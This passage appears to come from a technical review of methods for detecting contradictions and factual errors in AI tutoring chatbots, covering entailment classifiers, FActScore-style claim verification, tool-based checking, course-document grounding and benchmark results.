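DECODE covers much more than personal facts, but both datasets are about speakers who contradict themselves. Nie and colleagues' best method compares a message only with earlier messages by the same speaker. It would never compare a tutor's "You answered 48" with the student's answer if it were used unchanged. It could detect a tutor contradicting its own earlier messages, but not a tutor misreading the student, which is arguably the worse local error in tutoring.

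### One turn or the whole history

A checker that compares a claim with one earlier statement at a time can point to the statement behind each flag. Nie and colleagues return every earlier message whose score passes a second threshold. But this approach misses contradictions that appear only when the checker combines several statements. Welleck and colleagues say they leave these out.

In the tank problem, a capacity of 64 gallons is compatible with the tank starting 7/8 full, at 56 gallons. It is also compatible with the tank being half full, at 32 gallons, after the driver has used 12. The two statements rule out 64 gallons only when they are combined. A checker that compares the response with each statement as a separate premise will therefore accept "the tank holds 64 gallons", even if it does the arithmetic for each comparison perfectly.

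The alternative is to use the whole history as one long premise. Results differ by model. Nie and colleagues tried it with small classifiers fine-tuned on DECODE. The whole-history version did slightly better than the pairwise version on conversations like those it had trained on, but it had partly learned superficial patterns. When they deleted the contradicted messages, leaving nothing to contradict, it still predicted a contradiction about two times in three, compared with about one in five for the pairwise version.

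Lewis and colleagues found the opposite with large prompted models. By default, their system compares each new claim with a retrieved document and a running list of the assistant's earlier claims, but not with the conversation itself. If an assistant mentions a brother who lives out of town and later a brother in the city, the two claims do not clearly conflict in the list, because there could be two brothers, even though the conversation makes it obvious that there is only one. Adding the full conversation history raised the share of contradictions that GPT-5 detected from 15% to 86%. The list of earlier claims still helped most of the weaker models, presumably because it made the relevant statements easier to find, but it made little difference for GPT-5.

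A developer who uses a small classifier should therefore probably give it pairs, and one who uses a large model should give it the transcript. If the transcript of a long course of lessons is too long to include in full, a list of who said what is a reasonable substitute.

### A trained classifier or a prompted model

A trained classifier is small and fast, gives the same input the same score every time, and produces a probability that a developer can compare with a threshold. However, its weaknesses are a problem for mathematics. Shil and Samui (2026) argue in *SKG-Eval* that such classifiers tend to miss a changed number in an otherwise identical sentence, as in "boils at 100°C" and "boils at 90°C", because the shared words dominate the comparison. The error in "You answered 48" is of this kind.

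A prompted language model can follow rules written in plain English. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check chatbots that give emotional support. The model tests whether each place, time or event in a reply can be traced to something the user said or to a search result, and it does not check common-sense statements or general encouragement. For mathematics tutoring, Petukhova and colleagues use a judge model that looks for details the tutor has added to the problem, among other things. The judge receives the conversation, a reference solution, a good tutor reply and whether the student was right, so it does the local and global checks in a single call.

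Judges like these usually return a verdict rather than a probability, so developers have to adjust the wording of the prompt instead of τ. Petukhova and colleagues instruct the judge to "be strict", but nobody can predict how many more replies that will flag. Prompted models are also slower. Lewis and colleagues needed between 10 seconds and 3 minutes to check one conversation, depending on the model, which is acceptable for an audit but not for a student waiting for a reply.

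Shil and Samui propose a compromise in which a language model only extracts the facts from each turn, and fixed rules then compare them. One rule flags two facts that have nearly the same relation but different numbers. The comparison is reproducible and easy to inspect, but if the language model extracts a fact incorrectly, the rules will still compare it. People who can afford a current large model also have less reason to use fixed rules than they once did, since such a model is unlikely to miss a plain difference between 48 and 64.

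### How false alarms accumulate

Taking the highest score has a drawback, which is that every extra comparison is another chance to be wrong. In the 227 turns that Lewis and colleagues' annotators examined, there were 3.9 claims per turn on average. If a tutor's reply contains 4 claims and the history supplies 10 premises, the checker makes 40 comparisons. Suppose that each one wrongly reports a contradiction 1% of the time, independently of the rest. The probability of at least one false alarm is

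1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

so the checker would flag a third of all perfectly good replies. The problem gets worse as the lesson goes on.

| Comparisons | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 87% |

The error rate for each comparison would have to be about 0.13% to bring the rate for a reply with 40 comparisons down to 5%. A developer can move towards this by raising τ, but the check will then miss more real contradictions.

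Real contradictions are also rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. In the unfiltered conversations that Nie and colleagues collected, 381 of 8,933 messages (4.3%) were contradictions by the chatbot. If a tutor contradicted the history at that rate, and a checker caught every case but also flagged 33% of good replies, only about one flag in eight would be correct. The chatbots were from 2020 and people had sometimes goaded them, so a current tutor would probably contradict itself less often, which would make an even smaller share of the flags correct.

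The independence assumption is too pessimistic. A classifier that misjudges a claim against one premise will probably misjudge it against others, so the errors are concentrated in fewer replies. Most pairs are also about unrelated matters and easy to classify. But more comparisons still make an error more likely, which is a good reason to discard irrelevant premises before scoring. For example, a claim about the student's answer only needs to be compared with the student's answers.

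### Blocking, rewriting or warning

Once a checker has flagged a reply, the tutor can discard it and choose another, correct it, or show it with a warning.

Welleck and colleagues took the first approach, in a mild form. Their chatbot ranked a set of candidate replies with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, from best to worst, and the checker then lowered the score of each candidate i:

new sᵢ = sᵢ − λ × (s₁ − sₖ) × (contradiction score of i)

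With λ = 1, a top candidate that certainly contradicts the persona has its score lowered to that of the kth-ranked candidate. On one test set that the researchers deliberately filled with contradictory candidates, the share of first choices that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9%.

Nie and colleagues tried a similar method on BlenderBot, a leading chatbot of 2020. When the chatbot chose among 40 varied candidates, the share of replies that the checker flagged as contradictory fell from 29% to 1.1%, but the share that human judges found contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. Most of the apparent improvement came from choosing replies whose contradictions the checker failed to detect. So a developer who filters replies with a checker can't use the same checker to measure how well the filter works. When the candidates came from beam search, which tends to produce slight variations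 on one sentence, often none was free of contradictions.

Rewriting the response avoids that problem. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes earlier systems that explain a contradiction and then change the contradictory words, and others that ask a clarifying question. Asking seems especially suited to tutoring. If the checker flags "You answered 48", the tutor can ask "What did you get for x?", and the student loses a few seconds if the flag was wrong.

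Warnings look like the worst option for most purposes. If seven in eight are false, students will soon ignore all of them, even though they can easily judge a warning about their own words.

### What tutoring complicates

The *WANLI* guidelines support using "the student answered 64" as the premise. "X said that Y" is neutral towards Y because X can be wrong, although it entails that X believes Y. Verbs such as "know", "show" and "reveal" imply that Y is true. The reply "as you showed, the tank holds 64 gallons" therefore endorses the student's answer, while "you said the tank holds 64 gallons" does not.

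Not all training data follow this rule. De Marneffe and colleagues deliberately label conflicting reports as contradictions. In their example, eyewitnesses said that a man jumped over a subway turnstile, and leaked documents suggested that he walked in casually. Both reports could have been made, but someone comparing news stories would want to know about the conflict. The convention works badly for tutoring, because a classifier trained on it would tend to flag "the tank holds 32" however carefully the developer worded the premise.

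Strict logic gives another reason to keep track of speakers. If a checker records the student's wrong answer as a fact alongside the facts of the problem, the whole history cannot be true in any possible world. By the definition above, it then contradicts every reply, including the correct ones.

A tutoring chatbot might invent student work, for example by saying "You divided by 7" to a student who did not. The transcript neither entails nor contradicts this claim, so the relation is neutral, and a check for contradictions will not flag it. Nie and colleagues' classifier cannot distinguish such a claim from one the transcript supports, because it merges entailment and neutrality into one label.

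When a tutor makes a claim about what the student wrote, the checker should flag it unless something in the transcript entails it, because the transcript is a complete record of what the student typed. Petukhova and colleagues' prompt has a similar rule, which forbids numbers, calculations and details that are not in the problem or the student's history. Applied literally to the whole reply, that rule would also forbid a tutor from making up an easier example, so the stricter test should apply only to statements about the student and the problem. Even then, it can flag a true statement, because the student may have divided by 7 on paper without typing it.

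Many tutor replies, such as questions and hints, assert little or nothing, and removing such sentences before checking saves work. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, built a dataset for training a filter to do this. Their annotators sorted 1,317 sentences from conversations about Wikipedia articles, and about 60% were agreement, suggestions or opinions, which the researchers considered exempt from fact-checking.

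These exemptions do not carry over to tutoring. "Exactly!" is harmless agreement in a chat about painters, but from a tutor it means the student's answer is correct. The suggestion "Now divide both sides by 3" implies that dividing by 3 is a valid next step.

Questions also have presuppositions. The *WANLI* guidelines treat "When is Jane coming?" as entailing that Jane is coming, and "Why isn't Jane coming?" as contradicting it. A checker should likewise turn "Why did you subtract 12 twice?" into the claim that the student subtracted 12 twice.

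Tutors often use hypotheticals to show that a student's answer is wrong, such as "If the tank held 64 gallons, it would start with 56." Under the *WANLI* guidelines, "if X, then Y" is neutral towards both X and Y. But if the checker carelessly splits the reply into claims, it loses the "if" and produces "the tank starts with 56 gallons". Shil and Samui label each extracted fact as a statement, a piece of advice or a hypothetical, and for most kinds of conflict they compare only facts with the same label.

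Students revise their answers, and tutors should correct their own mistakes, so an accurate response can conflict with an earlier turn. If a student first answers 64 and then 32, "You now have 32" is accurate. Shil and Samui's system looks for phrases such as "change that to" and leaves the outdated fact out of the comparison. It doesn't delete the fact, so the tutor can still say later, "you first answered 64". But students rarely announce a revision so clearly, so recording the order of the answers is safer.

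A check on the tutor's own mistakes could use the rule from *AbductionBench* (2026), whose judge examines the steps of a model's reasoning and reports a contradiction only if the model never acknowledges or resolves it. A step that merely refines an earlier one doesn't count as a contradiction. This rule would flag a tutor that praises 64 and later states 32 without comment, but not one that says "I was wrong to say that 64 was correct."

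Refinements are harder to judge because an entailment score cannot distinguish them from accidental self-contradictions. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations to test judge models, includes a subtle kind of self-contradiction in which "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". A history tutor could make that change because it failed to stay consistent with what it said earlier, or because the student is ready for a fuller account. Teachers routinely refine what they have taught, for example by saying that negative numbers have no square roots and introducing imaginary numbers a few years later. A tutor can make a refinement easier to recognize by saying that it is adding a qualification.

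Conflicting numbers accounted for 29% of the contradictions that de Marneffe and colleagues collected from real sources, mostly news and Wikipedia. Simple rules can handle many of these. Their system, for example, treats "over 100" and "200" as compatible. But it takes algebra to see that 3x = 96 agrees with x = 32, or that a tank holding 28 gallons when 7/8 full can't have a capacity of 64 gallons.

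Much of the standard data for entailment deliberately avoids this kind of reasoning. Annotators for *PropSegmEnt* (2022) judged entailment claim by claim, and were told to accept common sense but generally not to choose entailment where the link needed complex reasoning or specialised knowledge. Such labels don't train a classifier to do algebra. It is better to check equations with a calculator or an algebra program, and use entailment to check who wrote which equation.

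### What a perfect check would miss

Even a checker that tracked speakers flawlessly and never misjudged a pair would pass any falsehood that was consistent with the conversation. Statements are consistent if they could all be true together, even if some of them are actually false. For example, "A US gallon is 5 litres" is false but contradicts nothing the student or the tutor has said about the tank. Similarly, a tutor that has taught a wrong rule since the start of term and applies it consistently will never trigger the check.

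Contradiction is symmetric, so it also doesn't show which statement is wrong. Suppose the tutor says "64 is correct" and, three turns later, "the tank holds 32". In practice, the checker flags the later statement, because that is the reply it is checking. If 32 is the right answer, blocking that reply suppresses the true statement and leaves the student with the false one. Always keeping the later statement would be no safer, because a tutor can also start out right and switch to a wrong answer when the student objects. Both statements can be false, as they would be if the tutor had said 64 and then 48. To decide which statement to keep, if either, the system needs the tank's actual capacity.

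## Verifying a response against established knowledge

Global factuality verification compares a response with knowledge from outside the conversation. If a tutor has said both that 64 is correct and that the tank holds 32 gallons, this comparison is used to find out how much the tank really holds. Researchers first built such systems to check claims made by people, often against Wikipedia, and later adapted them to text from language models.

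### The standard procedure

Most systems follow some version of these five steps.

1. Select the sentences that need checking.
2. Split them into claims.
3. Retrieve evidence for each claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole reply, or a decision about it.

Suppose a history tutor writes: "Good question! Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919, in the Hall of Mirrors. The treaty returned Alsace-Lorraine to France, and it came into force later that year." Every factual claim here is true except the last, because the treaty came into force in January 1920.

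Some parts of a tutoring response, such as "Good question!", are neither true nor false, so there is no point in looking them up. SAFE, a search-based checker from 2024, extracted claims from everything, which produced items such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps only verifiable claims, which it defines as those describing a single event or state, with the details of time and place that a reader needs to identify it. It excludes advice, opinions and fiction. When three people compared the two systems' lists of claims, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

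A tutoring chatbot needs a filter that exempts few sentences from fact-checking, because its advice often implies a factual claim. When Kamei and colleagues asked GPT-4, without fine-tuning it, which sentences needed no fact-checking, it exempted most of the sentences, including many that stated facts.

When a model splits a response into claims, each claim has to make sense alone, because the checker will look it up alone. For example, "It came into force later that year" has to become "the Treaty of Versailles came into force in 1919". Song and colleagues therefore show the model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) adds that the model must keep negations, quantities, dates and words like "may", and must not see the evidence while it splits, because the evidence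 might affect how it words the claims.

Language models can now reliably split simple text into separate claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 automatically extracted claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. Arguments are harder to split than facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, where any smaller piece loses the point. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) notes that bad splitting can make the later verdicts less accurate, and trains the splitting model partly on whether the verifier reaches the right verdict.

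A system can retrieve evidence by searching for passages that share words with the claim, passages with a similar meaning, or both kinds. Song and colleagues enter the claim into Google and keep the titles and excerpts of up to ten results. Their annotators found that the top result supported or contradicted the claim only 36% of the time.

**Judging.** This is textual entailment again, with the evidence as the premise. The same annotators judged 320 claims against the search results:

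| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Some part neither supported nor contradicted | 128 | 40% |
| Some part both supported and contradicted | 7 | 2% |

Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the last three rows into one category, "unsupported". This is reasonable for ranking models but would be misleading in a tutor. Only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims conflicted outright with the evidence, so a tutor that treated "unsupported" as "false" would retract many statements that nobody had shown to be wrong.

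*Retromorphic Testing* combines the results for individual claims by flagging the whole answer if any claim fails. This suits a tutor deciding whether to send a reply, but as in the local check, an answer with more claims is more likely to be flagged wrongly. Researchers comparing models usually prefer to average the results.

### FActScore

The best-known average comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. If A is the set of claims in a response y, and C is a chosen source of knowledge, then

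FActScore(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

A model's score is the mean over the questions it answered. The calculation is short for the history tutor's explanation, with an encyclopedia as C.

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919 | Yes |
| Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in the Hall of Mirrors | Yes |
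| The Treaty of Versailles returned Alsace-Lorraine to France | Yes |
| The Treaty of Versailles came into force in 1919 | No |
| **FActScore** | **3/4 = 75%** |

The score depends on how finely the model splits the text. If it also lists "Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles" and "the Treaty of Versailles is a treaty", the score rises to 5/6, or 83%, although the student reads the same words. This happens in practice, as when SAFE split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place".

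Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the measure: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They tested it by checking biographies against Wikipedia, because biographies roughly satisfy these assumptions. Lessons often violate the second assumption. If the tutor had given the right date but said that the treaty awarded Alsace-Lorraine to Germany, the score would still be 75%, and the student would have learned the opposite of what happened.

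In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71%. Those scores are out of date, but two patterns in the results are more likely to still hold. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, as one would expect from the singleton argument, and all the models made more errors later in a response than at the start.

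Paying people to check one biography cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. The best variant for each model came within two percentage points of the human score. But this score is an average, which can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims offset wrongly rejected ones. That is acceptable for a developer comparing two models, but a tutor deciding whether to send a sentence needs the verdict on that sentence to be right.

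FActScore measures only precision, so a model can score well by saying very little. Song and colleagues add a measure of recall. Let S be the number of supported claims and K the number expected in a full answer, which they set from the median across models. Then

P = S / (number of claims), R = min(S/K, 1), F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 6, the explanation of the treaty has P = 0.75 and R = 0.5, so F₁ = 0.6. Researchers still use this measure. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

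### More tools and more searches

A web search is a poor way to check a calculation or a piece of code, so *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) varies the kind of evidence with the task. The system extracts claims, writes queries, sends them to a tool, collects the results, and checks whether the results agree with the claims.

| Task | What counts as a claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | One fact, in at most 15 words | Results of two web searches |
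| Mathematics | One calculation | Python code that repeats it |
| Programming | A whole block of code | Its outputs on three test inputs, compared with those of three other solutions |
| Literature review | A paper's title, authors and year | A Google Scholar search for the title |

The check in the last row helps catch invented references, but it only establishes that a paper exists, not that it supports the tutor's claim. In the programming row, the language model writes the three other solutions itself and the majority output counts as correct, so if the model makes the same mistake consistently, the wrong output counts as correct.

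Checking calculations one at a time also misses mistakes between them. The student who got 64 wrote 7x − 96 = 4x + 96, which leads to 3x = 192 and then to 192 ÷ 3 = 64. If a tutor repeated and endorsed this working, a check of the arithmetic alone would pass the final step, because the division is right and the error came earlier, in the algebra.

Since 2025, much of the work has focused on letting a model control how long it searches. *OpenFC* (2026) instructs its model to look for evidence for and against a claim, to use only information available by a given date, and to choose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, unresolved and conflicting. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) adds a separate module that estimates the risk of accepting the current verdict and the likely benefit of one more search.

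Searching for more evidence does not always improve accuracy. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) let a model request a second round of retrieval. Accuracy rose from 38% to 48% on 63 real-world claims but fell from 60% to 56% on 55 claims about climate. The same model reached 87% and 71% on the two sets when given the evidence that human annotators had found, so most of its errors on the first set came from not having the right evidence.

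Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, found that when evidence is easy to find, errors arise mainly after retrieval. They tested a small open model on compact collections that contained the relevant passages. A single search retrieved complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, and more elaborate strategies used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the model had received complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model did not reach a definite verdict. In the other 18 it did, but the system's consistency rules overturned the verdict.

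One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model retrieved the right sentence and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but gave "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". When the researchers replaced the compact collections with the full ones, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the search strategies recovered the loss.

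This suggests that developers of a tutoring chatbot should work on the judging step first for core school syllabus topics, where evidence is easy to find. A better search matters more for topics such as minor historical figures, because evidence on them is harder to find.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) takes a cheaper route and removes doubtful claims without judging them one by one. Each claim c in an answer to question x gets the score

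R(c) = the maximum over documents d of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)

where sim measures similarity of meaning and negative products count as zero. The system drops claims that score below a threshold, which the researchers calibrate on examples with known verdicts. This probably works better on irrelevant inventions than on the errors students are likely to meet. "Came into force in 1919" and "came into force in 1920" are about equally similar to an article on the treaty.

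### Comparing several answers

A system can also check a response without outside evidence by putting the same question to the model several times and comparing the answers. This assumes that the answers will agree if the model has learned the fact and vary if it hasn't. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai.

Inoubli, Boussema and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring with 4D Personalization and Hallucination Detection*, built such a check into a tutor for actuarial mathematics, which 47 university students used in late 2025. The system generates five responses and groups those with similar meanings. If pᵢ is the share of responses in group i, the semantic entropy is

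H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is 0 if all five agree and ln 5, about 1.6, if all five differ. The system also computes U, the share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) to which the model gave a probability below 0.4. It flags the response if

0.6 × H/1.6 + 0.4 × U > 0.5

The table applies this to made-up sets of answers to the tank problem, with U = 0.3 throughout.

| Five answers | H | Combined score | Flagged? |
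|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 32, 32, 32, 32 | 0 | 0.12 | No |
| 32, 32, 32, 32, 64 | 0.50 | 0.31 | No |
| 32, 32, 32, 64, 48 | 0.95 | 0.48 | No |
| 32, 64, 48, 16, 96 | 1.61 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 64, 64, 64, 64, 64 | 0 | 0.12 | No |

The last row shows a problem with the whole approach. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, H is 0 and the combined score can't exceed 0.4, even if the model was unsure of every word, so the check can never flag the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models get larger, and that four common detection methods all performed poorly on them. When Kalai and colleagues made models answer twice and abstain if the answers differed, the remaining wrong answers were of this kind.

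The check flagged 36 of the actuarial tutor's 450 recommendations. 73% of the flags were correct, which matters because the main concern was instructors' time. The published recall of 65% deserves less weight because nobody read the 414 unflagged recommendations. Inoubli and colleagues calculated recall by assuming that the 450 contained 40 hallucinations.

Comparing several sampled answers is most useful when there is nothing to look up, and as a low-effort first filter. It measures whether the model's answers are consistent, but models, like people, repeat many misconceptions very consistently.

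### Computing the answer

When a problem has a definite answer, a program can often check a response by calculating instead of searching. For example, substituting the student's 64 into the tank equation immediately shows that it is wrong.

*AMTFV* (2026) has a language model write down what needs verifying and what kind of result to expect, then choose a tool. The tools include SymPy, which does algebra, and Z3, which tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. *ACE-TA* (2026) builds solutions for programming lessons in small steps and runs the code at each step, revising if something fails, so that an error does not carry through to the end.

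Khanmigo, the tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, has a "math agent" that verifies calculations and expressions while the student waits. DiCerbo's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, written when Khanmigo ran on GPT-4o, reports that the tutor was more accurate when it had the exercise's human-written steps, hints and solution before it evaluated anything. For a fixed set of exercises, using a reference solution is probably the easiest way to verify responses.

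Software can correctly solve an equation that misstates the student's problem. Suppose a model translates the tank problem as 7/8x − 12 = 1/2, omitting the x on the right. SymPy will return about 14.3 gallons, and the checker will reject the correct answer, 32.

This difficulty is greater with proofs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, but it requires a formal language that few students can write. In *LeanTutor*, Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate each line of a student's proof into Lean, then compiled the result. If Lean reported only that the proof was unfinished, the system accepted the line and moved on to the next. It treated any other error as the student's mistake.

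The researchers tested this on elementary proofs about whole numbers, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Given a teacher's solution for reference, it translated 57% of individual steps correctly, but got every step right in only 18% of the correct proofs. A current model would do much better. Two kinds of failure would become rarer without going away:

- A bad translation of a good step makes Lean report an error, so the tutor corrects a student who was right.
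- A translation that silently repairs a bad step makes Lean accept something the student never wrote. When the model mistranslated a step, it had copied one from the teacher's solution 51% of the time, so this is a realistic danger.

Lean also doesn't check the hint that the student receives. *LeanTutor* searches for a next step that compiles, and a language model then turns that step and the error message into a hint in plain English. On 21 faulty proofs that the system had translated successfully, graders rated its hints 3.7 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.1 for the same model without Lean. Both scored 3.4 for identifying the student's error.

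### Using only approved course documents

Some student questions can't be answered with an encyclopedia or a calculator. If a chatbot invents a late-work penalty, for instance, the error can be caught only by checking the syllabus. For such questions, a designer can define "knowledge" as a set of instructor-approved documents and require every answer to follow from them.

Jill Watson is an AI teaching assistant from the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti et al., 2024) describes a version built on ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 at the time. Before a course begins, the system splits the syllabus, slides and textbook into overlapping passages of at least 500 characters. ChatGPT then summarizes each passage to bring together related details, such as an exam and its date, that may appear on different lines.

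1. It fills in references, so that "When is it due?" becomes "When is Assignment 2 due?"
2. It finds the 20 passages closest in meaning to the question and takes the best five.
3. It asks ChatGPT to answer from those five passages alone, citing the document and page, or to admit that they don't contain the answer. In that case it tries the next five.
4. It asks ChatGPT whether the five passages entail the answer.
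5. If they don't, it still shows the answer, with a warning that confidence is low and that the student should check it.

Because step 4 requires entailment, and not just the absence of a contradiction, an invented penalty should trigger the warning.

Four students wrote 150 questions about an AI course, including some that the documents could not answer. Human graders passed 76.7% of the new Jill Watson's answers and 31.3% of those from OpenAI's Assistants service, which had the same documents and underlying model. An older Jill Watson, which relied on a hand-built database, passed 26.0%. The graders also marked which failures could harm a student by misleading them. Calculated from the published percentages, the new Jill Watson had 2 such failures and the Assistants service had 17.

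These differences are large, but they are for the system as a whole. Taneja and colleagues did not run Jill Watson without the entailment test, and there is good reason to doubt that the test contributed much to the pass rate, because it adds a warning without changing the answer. Better retrieval and the instruction to admit ignorance are more likely explanations. The evaluation also did not measure how often the warning appeared on wrong answers or on right ones, which a school would want to know.

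The first classroom deployment, in autumn 2023, had neither the warning nor the citations. When a student asked about a project called RPM, Jill Watson expanded the name as "Resource Planning and Management". It corrected this to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a kind of visual reasoning test, only because the student knew enough to object. An entailment test would probably have caught the error, since the course documents presumably never mention resource planning.

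Restricting knowledge also has drawbacks. A check against the course notes alone would flag a true remark that goes beyond them and miss a mistake in them. Five passages are too few for questions that need a whole chapter, such as a request for a summary. The choice of documents also determines who is responsible for errors, and many instructors will reasonably prefer that students get the course's version, even if it is imperfect.

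### What verification cannot settle

Several difficulties would remain if every step worked perfectly.

The most basic problem with checking responses against established knowledge is that sources have gaps and mistakes. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported. In one case, a Wikipedia table correctly showed one award for a film's director, but the text contradicted it by mentioning several. In other cases, the annotators inferred that a claim was false because the person's page didn't mention it. That inference is reasonable for an actor's most famous film, but much less so for a minor job.

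Teachers also simplify on purpose. A tutor may tell an eight-year-old that matter has three states, and a verifier that uses an encyclopedia could mark this wrong because the encyclopedia lists plasma as a fourth. Using the class textbook as the source avoids this problem, but the verifier will then reject a correct answer when a child asks what the Sun is made of and the tutor says plasma. It would be better to store the grade level with each claim and check whether the statement is acceptable at that level. A search engine is of little help with this check because it requires a judgment about teaching.

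Contested questions, such as what caused the First World War, have no single right verdict. *OpenFC*'s "conflicting" label is better than forcing a choice, and a tutor can do better still by attributing the view, because a checker can verify a claim like "some historians argue that…". Some facts also change over time. The number of known moons of Saturn keeps rising, so a student who gives a correct, current answer may contradict the textbook and lose a mark in the exam.

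Because the procedure checks each claim separately, it can also approve a response that is misleading as a whole. For example, the tutor might tell the student who got 64, "Your first equation is right, and you divided 192 by 3 correctly." Both claims are true, but almost any student would wrongly conclude that 64 is the answer.

Omissions cause the same kind of trouble. In an example from Min and colleagues, a short biography of Mary I of England says that she lost her place in the line of succession and that her half-brother became king, but not how she regained her place and became queen. Each sentence may be accurate, but a student could not use them to answer the obvious exam question. Checking for omissions requires a list of what a good answer should contain. K only counts claims, so it cannot replace that list.

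Counting claims works especially badly for hints. A good hint, such as "What do you get if you add 12 to both sides?", makes no claims, so its FActScore would be 0/0 and its F₁ is 0 by definition. A bad hint, such as "Have you thought about subtracting 12 again?", can escape detection because it asserts nothing false, even though it sends the student in the wrong direction.

Verification takes time, which limits how much checking a tutor can do in a live conversation. Song and colleagues found that two of SAFE's steps alone took 35 minutes for 100 claims when run one after another on GPT-4, or about 21 seconds per claim. Specialised checks are much faster: the sampling check in the actuarial tutor added 0.8 seconds. Khan Academy reduced Khanmigo's delays by trial and error between October 2025 and April 2026. Telling the math agent to be more concise saved three seconds per response on average,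 and a quick test of whether a message needed checking saved about another 0.3 seconds. Measured math accuracy held steady in both cases. It seems better to save time by skipping unnecessary checks than by rushing the others.

Finally, the verifier may make the same factual errors as the tutor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. Jill Watson has this risk because ChatGPT both writes and checks the answer, although access to the passages should help.

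Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, n judges with average correlation ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. For a tutor, a second source of a different kind is likely to be worth more than a fourth or fifth language model. A calculator has many limitations, but it did not learn arithmetic from the same web pages as the tutor.

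## How both kinds of checker perform on test sets

To test a checker, researchers give it responses that somebody has already labelled as right or wrong and count how often its verdicts match the labels. The score therefore depends on who made the labels and where the errors in the responses came from, as well as on the checker.

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong responses that the checker flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Macro F1 averages two F1 scores, one for finding the wrong responses and one for finding the good ones. Macro F1 is harder to inflate than accuracy when errors are rare. If 24% of responses are wrong, a checker that never flags anything has an accuracy of 76% but a macro F1 of 43%.

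### Contradictions in small talk

Early results for local checks looked very good. In 2020, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier on DECODE, their collection of conversations in which people deliberately contradicted themselves. It classified 93.2% of the test conversations correctly, or 80.9% when it also had to identify exactly which messages were involved. On conversations between people and chatbots, it was 84.7% accurate.

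The training data made a large difference. When trained on Dialogue NLI, the earlier collection of mostly personal facts, the same classifier scored 76.5% on the human-written conversations and 75.3% on those with chatbots. Models that did well on the human-written conversations also didn't necessarily do well on those with chatbots. Of the four models fine-tuned on DECODE, BART scored highest on the human-written conversations, at 94.5%, but only 79.2% on those with chatbots.

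Half of the conversations in these tests contained a contradiction, far more than a real chatbot would produce. Nie and colleagues therefore also ran their best classifier on every chatbot message in the original, unfiltered conversations. It caught 74.3% of the 381 contradictions, but only 23.9% of its flags were correct (about 280 correct flags and 900 false ones).

They thought the classifier might still be good enough for strict blocking. This is plausible for small talk, where another reply will usually do just as well, but a tutoring chatbot would throw away three good replies for every bad one. The classifier was more useful for comparing whole systems. Its average score for each chatbot correlated at 0.81 with the rate at which people found contradictions in that chatbot's messages.

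### Natural errors and errors written to order

*HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test built from conversations in which one speaker answers questions using a supplied passage. A reply counts as a hallucination if it contradicts the passage, or if neither the passage nor the conversation supports it. The test therefore mixes checking against the conversation with checking against a document.

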